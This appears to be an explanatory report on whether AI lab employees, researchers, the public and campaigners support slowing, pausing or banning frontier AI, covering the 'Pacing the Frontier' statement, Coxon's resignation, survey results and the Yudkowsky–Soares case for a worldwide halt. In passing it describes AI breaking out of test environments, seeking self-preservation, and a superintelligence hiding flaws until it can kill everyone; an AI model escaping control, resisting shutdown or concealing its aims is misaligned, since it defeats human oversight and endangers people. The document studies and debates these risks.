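| Google | 191 | about 2% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment there |
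| Meta | 62 | not available | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |

The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and included Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. The percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include sales and office staff and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

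Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatories, both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without defying their employer. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it.

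### Why people who oppose a pause could sign

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down at some later point. The signatories ask for a means of slowing AI development without saying whether anyone should use it, so someone who expects never to need it can still sign.

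Many of the 70 public comments on the list express this view. Song calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, but thinks nobody could invent it safely in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, believes pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather see a planned attempt than a sudden one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.

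In an explanation that thezvi reproduces, Vie McCoy of OpenAI is "not in favor of stopping" and wants AI to eliminate disease and death, but thinks coordination now could reduce the risk of disaster. McCoy also promises to oppose a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed", which is an objection to conditional prohibitions as well as permanent ones.

Other signatories want more than the option to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, thinks "we may urgently want to enact an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an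 indefinite ban". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

These people had good reason to sign too, because an international ban would be easier to enforce if governments had already built the tools to enforce an international speed limit on AI development. Both would require many of the same tools, including ways to detect large training runs and check that rivals were complying.

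Even those who want a slowdown mean different things by the word. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants companies to agree to shift more of their effort into safety, without slowing research and development. Dylan Moore of OpenAI would accept a slowdown only if other countries joined and could not cheat, because he wants the United States to keep its lead. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google is one of the few who suggest when the option of a slowdown might no longer be needed. He writes that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and that the world needs the option of a coordinated slowdown until they can.

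Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects to the statement's vagueness. The phrase "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of their test environments, which the public has already heard about, or to machines that replace humanity. He suspects that readers will understand it in the first sense and that many signatories mean the second. thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks this was the right choice because a more explicit statement would have had fewer signatures.

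The ambiguity makes it harder to tell what lab staff want. The signatures are good evidence that many of them, including some of the most senior, fear what will happen when AI automates AI research, but they cannot be counted as support for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* even says that the signatories do not agree with each other.

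### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years pretraining models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, signed the statement in July and resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares there would have vested after six (*Scoop*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI.

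Jacob Coxon's proposals were milder than his language. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI fears* (2026) quotes much of his post. He hoped that the Hugging Face attack would make American labs more willing to sign pacing agreements. He also thought that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This would be a temporary pause, but he did not say how long it should last or what condition would end it. He urged other lab researchers to "call for different conditions" and did not tell them all to resign.

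In an interview with WIRED, Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI begin by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements to follow (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026). He remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for pacing in an essay, which Coxon described as "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

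Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expects the race will eventually force it to. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* reports that he thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic responded to the same competitive pressure in February by dropping a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone.

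Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and kept his job. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he said that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one.

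Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers put the probability far lower, some at effectively zero. But others at Anthropic share Hubinger's concern. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

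Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger, and both signed the statement, so their beliefs about the size of the risk do not explain why one left and the other stayed. They also had to decide whether their own work made things better or worse in a race that would continue without them. A researcher can want the whole world to stop and still think that, until it does, the most careful company should have good alignment researchers. Hubinger may hold roughly this view. In 2025 Soares mentioned him as someone who could apparently call for a stop and keep working at Anthropic.

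People who agree on the probability of extinction can still have reason to prefer different policies, because the choice depends on how much a particular kind of stop would change that probability and on its other drawbacks. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%. One expects a two-year pause to cut it to 5%, and so should support the pause. The other expects the pause to hand the lead to a careless developer and raise the risk to 15%, and so should oppose it.

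Whether a person resigns also doesn't reliably show which policy they support. Coxon left and praised a plan that rejects a pause. An Anthropic employee who was still working on making models more capable wrote in 2025 that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course.

### Should staff say that they would prefer a ban?

That employee was replying to an essay by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Bagiński and Buteau argued that people who had joined AI companies hoping to make them safer, and who would prefer a ban to the present race, should say so publicly, even while they continue to work there. They meant a conditional prohibition, lasting at least until people knew how to build advanced AI safely.

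Bagiński and Buteau argued that governments and companies will not agree to stop unless each knows that others would stop too. They said politicians who hear about the risk want to know whether the experts would support a halt, and may conclude that the race is acceptable if the researchers closest to the technology stay silent. They also asked companies to let their staff speak without retaliation, and wanted outsiders to praise lab employees who spoke up and to be sceptical about the motives of those who didn't.

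Several lab employees replied, and they gave quite different reasons for where they stood.

Gao wrote that racing to build superintelligence "before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. The Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a moratorium of a few decades on all capabilities progress would be an improvement. The employee's confidence rose to 80% if the moratorium began later, but they were much more pessimistic about one that didn't cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. Their first choice was probably to slow development by a factor of five to ten while keeping the option to pause, because a very long halt would leave humanity exposed to other dangers.

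The same employee explained why someone with these views would work on capabilities. They thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they considered the resulting acceleration a downside. They said they would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way and would act on it, but they did not believe this was true.

**A ban might be good, but it is politically unrealistic.** Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, could see the appeal of a ban in theory but did not think it was "remotely politically tractable". He expected governments to implement it badly even if some important people supported it. He also doubted that alignment was so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. He therefore thought that researchers who wanted to influence policy would achieve more by arguing for measures that were more likely to happen.

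Nanda also noted that agreeing with Gao's sentence committed people to very little. People who expected researchers to solve alignment in time could agree with it and keep racing, and so could people who opposed any government ban. "I wish we could coordinate" doesn't address whether coordination would work, which Nanda considered the main question.

Another participant had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 but now thought it had been premature. They thought a pause would probably be finite, and that researchers would make better use of it in a few years, when there would be stronger evidence of misalignment and AI systems could help with the research. They also thought calling for a pause too early could use up political support needed later. This objection to the timing of a pause is close to the reasoning behind Scott Alexander's Surgical Pause.

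Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he supported neither a ban nor a pause on AI development, though he was glad that Gao had spoken his mind. Another OpenAI employee also supported neither, arguing that a ban or pause would deprive people of the benefits of AI, break promises, and create a compute overhang. This employee thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, partly because people would respond as the danger became clear.

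Yet the same person, who rejected even a temporary halt to AI in general, would "happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence), the one kind of system they thought could threaten humanity. For someone who wants the benefits of AI soon, a narrow ban may be much easier to accept than a broad pause, so a pause should not be assumed to be the more moderate position. But lawmakers would have to define in advance which systems were dangerous, which would be difficult.

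### Why Barak would not sign the 2025 Statement

In October 2025, Barak replied to Max Tegmark, who had written about why people in AI safety should sign the Statement on Superintelligence. Barak agreed that AI needed thoughtful regulation, but he would not sign because he found the Statement vague and hard to put into practice, and thought laws based on it would have bad results.

He objected that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, let alone on how working towards it differs from working on AI in general. He also believed transparency was essential to making AI safe, and expected a prohibition to push companies or countries into developing it in secret.

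Tegmark's post had partly answered the first objection. In his view, legislators and experts work out the exact wording of a law once there is broad agreement that they need one, so the Statement only had to express that agreement. This is a reasonable account of how many laws come about, but it does not help much if the line between superintelligence and other advanced AI proves impossible to draw, and it does not address the worry about secrecy. Inspectors might reduce secrecy, but they would need the kind of verification tools that "Pacing the Frontier" says the world lacks.

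Barak, Gao and Nanda all signed that statement in July 2026. In 2025, one of them had wished for a coordinated stop, one had thought a ban unattainable, and one had opposed both a ban and a pause. They may have changed their minds since then, but the statement's request was compatible with all three views.

### Do staff hide their support for a stop?

Bagiński and Buteau suspected that many lab employees wanted a stop but kept quiet because they feared their colleagues or employers. Some evidence supports this. Tegmark wrote that someone at one of the top companies had told him they would have signed the 2025 Statement if they had not feared the effect on their career. He offered to hold signatures back until five, ten or any other number of colleagues had also agreed to sign. In the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's essay, a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma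 of fear" about speaking publicly, but said that in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear.

Nanda described how the pressure works in the most detail. He said large companies let employees give interviews if they trust them not to generate hostile headlines, and communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. He guessed that a researcher who used an interview to call for a stop would lose permission to give more, and would risk being fired only if they kept giving them anyway. He worried more that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He advised the public to assume that anyone who represents a large company in the media is not fully speaking their mind.

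Soares thought this was a serious problem because a company that silenced researchers for saying the world should stop developing advanced AI, while citing their work as a reason to continue, would be using them to make the race look safer than it is.

Nearly a quarter of the early signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, even though it made a mild request that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed. They may have wanted to avoid attention online rather than trouble at work, but people who hesitate to put their names to a mild request would presumably hesitate more to put them to a call for a ban.

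Many employees, however, have spoken bluntly under their own names. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Carroll used a public list to raise the possibility of an indefinite ban, and some lab staff have since endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said that expressing such views inside the company had not hurt them much socially, but did not expect the same at other labs. Barak encouraged OpenAI colleagues to sign the 2025 Statement if they wanted to. He did not believe they would suffer for it, and as far as he knew, nobody there had faced trouble for signing a petition in favour of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

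Barak's assurance is some evidence, but he was arguing against the Statement at the time, and an employee who agrees with the company doesn't experience how it treats dissent. The examples of outspoken staff are also mostly about risk. It is now common for people at Anthropic to say that AI might kill everyone, and the chief executive says similar things himself, but it is still rare for employees to say that all the companies, including their own, should be shut down.

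Coxon reports that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press, but that does not mean they privately want a ban. Nanda takes the risk seriously but thinks campaigning for a ban is a mistake, and he asked his critics to remember that people may keep quiet because they disagree. In 2025 he would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees had been willing to call publicly for every lab to be shut down. Soares accepted that 50 might be hard to find, but thought even 12 respected people speaking out at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

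Some of the employees who have stayed silent therefore probably support a stop, with more support at some companies than at others. Public statements can't show how many do, because employees who are afraid to call for a ban and those who think it's a bad idea both say nothing.

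## What do surveys show about researchers' support for slowing or stopping AI?

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers would like AI to advance more slowly, but that far fewer want it to stop. In a survey published in 2025, most opposed a halt. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked researchers to choose between a temporary pause, a conditional prohibition and a permanent ban, so nobody knows how many support each.

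### The closest questions

The most recent evidence comes from a survey the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing. It covered 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. If both figures come from the same survey, more than one in ten chose stopping, though they might have meant anything from a pause of a few months to a permanent ban.

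About 64% of these researchers thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term. At least a tenth therefore believed both, and people who believe both have more reason to want a delay than a permanent ban. Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers, and even if it had picked them at random, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

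The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, came closer to asking about a conditional prohibition. In March 2025, it published a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them from academia, with a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal as halting AGI research until methods exist to fully control such systems. Full control is a stricter condition than having safety mechanisms, so a researcher could reject that proposal and still accept a pause with a less strict condition.

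RTInsights also describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. Someone like Neel Nanda, who saw the appeal of a ban but thought it politically hopeless, might therefore count among the opponents. Far fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) and warns readers to bear this self-selection in mind.

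Most AAAI respondents also saw little immediate danger that would justify stopping, since 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Expectations may have changed since then. In the Cybernews survey, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years.

One survey did include "never" as an answer option. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

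The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, with about 36% preferring rapid development. Field found little consensus within or between the groups. He reports the share who chose "never" only in a bar chart.

Even an exact figure for how many researchers answered "never" would not measure support for a permanent ban, because someone can think that humanity should never build AGI and still doubt that governments should outlaw it. "Eventually, but not soon" is just as hard to translate into policy, because it is compatible with a ten-year pause, a conditional prohibition, or slow and steady work with no halt.

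### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
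| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards it. Yet all three groups thought technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, and none thought safety work was a waste of time. These answers suggest that respondents support safety research more than measures that would hold AI back.

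The gap between safety researchers and the other respondents is large but based on very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from seven respondents. By the same reasoning, about 14 respondents came from industry, and the 36% of them who preferred rapid development were five people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the work, so they can't represent AI safety researchers as a whole.

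Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, with an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted it never. Field suspects that much of the scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, because people who knew its terminology were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the link is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The link may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases about the dangers of AI, their opinions barely changed.

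### What 25 researchers said about red lines

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

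The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea. The interviewers defined these as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. The response could be a halt, but it could also be an inspection or new safeguards, so a person can support red lines and oppose a pause.

The objections were mostly practical. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it was meant to capture. Kaplan makes the same complaint about limits based on perplexity. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might reach a chosen threshold without anything terrible happening, in which case a ban on going further would have done harm without any benefit. A former employee of a frontier company worried that governments would set the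 limits either too early, and lose benefits, or too late to help.

Another former employee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is harder for a company to argue its way past, which matters if the company judges its own safety.

Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. One of them wanted governments to see what was happening and make informed decisions as AI developed. Reporting alone would not slow AI development, but a government that later wanted a pause would need the information.

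Field and colleagues chose participants for their range of opinion rather than at random, so agreement among 20 of the 25 participants does not mean that 80% of researchers agree. The interviews do show that fear of recursive self-improvement can be widespread among people who disagree about how to limit it. All of this evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face and the appeals for pacing in 2026.

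The interviews also suggest that "industry" is too broad a category to represent the people building frontier AI. Researchers at frontier companies said their managers encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself, while academics were often sceptical. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being treated as "a bit of a crackpot". Yet in Field's earlier survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks were overstated. The industry group included engineers and researchers in any AI-related job, so their answers don't show what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI think.

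### The large surveys

University College London (UCL) ran a far larger survey in June and July 2024, emailing 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 of the responses, most of them from people at universities or research organisations. When asked how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

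Someone who wants AI to develop slightly slower than the maximum possible speed would disagree with that statement, and so would someone who wants a permanent ban.

The four in ten who disagreed probably had many different reasons. When the UCL team asked respondents what one thing most worried them about AI, only about 3% of responses concerned existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Far more respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, misinformation or jobs, and 1% were most worried that progress would stall or pause. Most of those who disagreed must therefore have been more worried about something other than existential risk or alignment and control, and a slower pace might satisfy them without a halt to frontier AI.

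About half the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, possibly because they saw little point in delaying something they expected to happen anyway. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of the others).

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that researchers want the public involved once the technology exists rather than in deciding what to develop. Researchers with that view might accept the 2025 Statement's requirement of scientific consensus for lifting the prohibition but object to its requirement of public support, which would give the public a veto.

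An earlier survey, from October 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted, so the forecast assumes no long pause.

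Some researchers thought the AI Impacts questions were biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited but declined because he thought many of the questions took the view of "AI-doomer" campaigners for granted (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If other sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts found similar response rates across most groups it could compare, which is some reassurance, but people with similar careers in the same country can still disagree about AI.

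### Bans on sentient AI

One survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), asked AI researchers directly about government bans, but only on AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive or feel things from its own point of view. It surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024. Each person saw a random seven of 14 statements about governance and risk, so only about half of them rated any one statement. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

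| Proposal | Researchers' average | Researchers who agreed or disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban AI with subjective experience | −0.91 | 66% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build it | −0.70 | 59% disagreed, 17% agreed |
| Discourage its development | −0.53 | not available |
| Developers should begin implementing safeguards now | +0.79 | 68% agreed |

Researchers opposed a legal ban more strongly than they opposed developers choosing never to build such systems. This is further reason to suspect that reading "never" answers in Field's survey as support for a ban would overstate that support. Researchers were also far more willing to require safeguards than to rule the technology out.

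These results are only indirect evidence of researchers' views on banning superintelligence, because an AI could be sentient or superintelligent without being both. One argument for banning sentient AI is that people might mistreat it, which is a separate concern from losing control of it. Only 46% of the researchers thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

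### How the US public compares

The US public seems more willing than researchers to rule out a technology. When Dreksler and colleagues put the same statement to both groups, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, more than twice the share of researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the poll released with the 2025 Statement, 30% of 2,000 US adults said superintelligence should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only once it was shown to be safe. No pollster has offered AI researchers the same choice, so the size of the gap on superintelligence is unknown.

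### Why the figures are hard to compare

Polls of the public show how much the wording matters, because pollsters have asked about stopping AI in several different ways. In September 2026 alone, three US polls gave three different impressions:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Public First, polling for Politico, found that 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, while 22% did not know (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)).
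- Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

The differences don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes the Politico question as a choice between pausing because AI was already advanced enough and continuing for the sake of large benefits. Someone who wanted slower progress without a halt would have had to pick the option closer to their view. Data for Progress combined a pause and a ban in one question, so its 68% includes people who wanted the pause and only tolerated the ban, as well as people who wanted the ban and only tolerated the pause.

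Support for a conditional prohibition can also look high on one question and low on another in the same poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that US voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. Yet 82% of the same 1,007 likely voters supported a conditional prohibition that was not called a "ban", saying companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Some of these voters may have seen proof of control as one of the safeguards and taken "ban" to mean something permanent.

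A "ban" can also restrict how people use AI rather than how capable it may become. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) separates "soft" measures, such as slowing AI development, from "strong" ones, such as bans. One of its examples of a ban is the European Union's prohibition on identifying people by real-time biometric surveillance, which does not stop companies from training more powerful models.

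Sampling is a bigger problem for surveys of researchers than for most public polls. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started its survey, but the answers it analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited. About 40% of the 4,260 respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. The random error on that figure is only about 1.5 percentage points, but this ignores the people who did not reply, and a larger sample with the same bias would not fix that. If only 20% of those who did not reply were opposed, the true share among everyone invited would be about 21%.

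Polls that anyone can join are even weaker evidence. In a poll of 1,787 Live Science readers, 46% wanted AI development to stop immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until there were safeguards (Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*). The respondents chose to take part after reading about the danger of machines surpassing humans.

### A question that would separate the positions

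A better survey would say which technology it meant, whether other countries would take part, and what would end the stop. For example, it could ask:

*Suppose governments could make sure that every country and company obeyed. What should they do about developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks?*

1. Allow it under existing laws.
2. Allow it, but require safeguards or limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.
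3. Halt it for a fixed period of up to five years, after which work may resume.
4. Prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public consents.
5. Prohibit it permanently, even if scientists come to agree that developers can build it safely.
6. Don't know.

Anyone who chose the fourth answer should then estimate how likely it is that scientists and the public would ever agree to lift the prohibition, and how soon. These estimates would distinguish respondents who expect a long pause from those who expect a permanent ban.

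The survey should also repeat the question without the promise that everyone would obey. People who like the idea of a ban but doubt it could work might answer the two versions differently, and the difference would show how much of the opposition comes from doubts about enforcement. A third version could cover models only slightly more capable than today's, to identify people who, like one OpenAI employee, reject a general pause but would ban dangerous superintelligence.

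## Which safety researchers and campaigners want a ban without end?

Most prominent advocates of a government ban on superintelligence want the ban to end one day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, but they think a ban neither could nor should last forever. The campaign group PauseAI would lift its proposed pause once people knew how to build advanced AI safely and keep it under democratic control. Stop AI is the best-known group that wants a permanent ban, and a few writers on online forums suspect that humanity would be better off if nobody ever built superintelligence.

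### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. The thesis of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is narrower than its title. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. A person could accept this and still hope to build superintelligence later, with other techniques and a better understanding.

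Yudkowsky gives his reasons for a ban in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI talks like a person, and nobody decides what those numbers do. He expects some methods of control that work on weaker AI to fail on a superintelligence. Engineers usually find such problems by trial and error, but a superintelligence might hide a problem until it was able to kill everyone, so they might not get a chance to try again.

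Yudkowsky wants a law that stops AI capabilities from growing well before they reach superintelligence, because nobody knows how close the danger is. The law would have to apply everywhere, since a data centre in Iceland could produce a superintelligence that killed people on the other side of the planet. Stopping one person or company would achieve little. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky writes, Google would replace him, and if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5% of the people.

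Under the worldwide law that Yudkowsky wants, governments would gather the specialised chips that large AI models need in a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. They would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He wants the law to be worldwide because stopping one company would leave the rest of the industry running, and he rejects violence by individuals for the same reason.

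Yudkowsky claims that a partial slowdown would achieve almost nothing because he expects alignment to be so hard that researchers will need far more than an extra year or two. Amodei thinks that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk, so he considers a modest delay worthwhile.

### Smarter humans as the way out

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't think a ban could last forever, because researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the ban. They would not want it to last forever even if it could. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They support a ban because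 they think superintelligence is so dangerous, "not because we hate AI, or technology, or scientific progress".

Yudkowsky and Soares plan to use the ban to gain several decades, during which biotechnology could make people much more intelligent. Researchers with this greater intelligence would then work out how to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's scientists rely too much on trial and error for a problem that has to be solved on the first attempt. They imagine researchers with such good judgement that they would never predict a project would finish on time and under budget unless it really would.

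A commenter discussing the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a blunter footnote, which says both men think humanity should not try to solve alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. The footnote mentions uploading (running a person's mind on a computer) as one way to become smarter.

This plan helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a ban lasting decades. Children whose genes doctors had altered before birth would need more than twenty years to become researchers, even if the technique were ready now. But the two men name no test for when researchers are clever enough. Enhanced researchers would presumably also be better at building dangerous AI, so the ban would have to hold while their abilities grew. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that research on existing models would give people enough partial understanding to build much more efficient AI, which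 they still could not align, long before scientists fully understood the models.

A critic on an AI safety forum likes the idea of pausing until human enhancement arrives but thinks MIRI's treaty lacks a good exit plan. The critic also thinks the treaty would substantially slow safety research on current kinds of AI, which it should speed up. The critic would let an international body approve more powerful systems once developers could make a credible case that those systems were safe.

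### Published conditions for ending a halt

PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries. Its October 2024 proposal would allow developers to train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety (PauseAI, 2024). Even then, PauseAI would insist on "strong democratic control", because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. If alignment proved unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow anyone to train such systems.

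PauseAI's pause is a conditional prohibition that would last forever if nobody could meet the conditions. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) began to call it a "temporary pause" and replaced the reference to GPT-4 in the opening line with "the most powerful general AI systems". The new wording makes the group's hopes clearer, but ending the pause still depends on safety and democratic control, and no end date is set.

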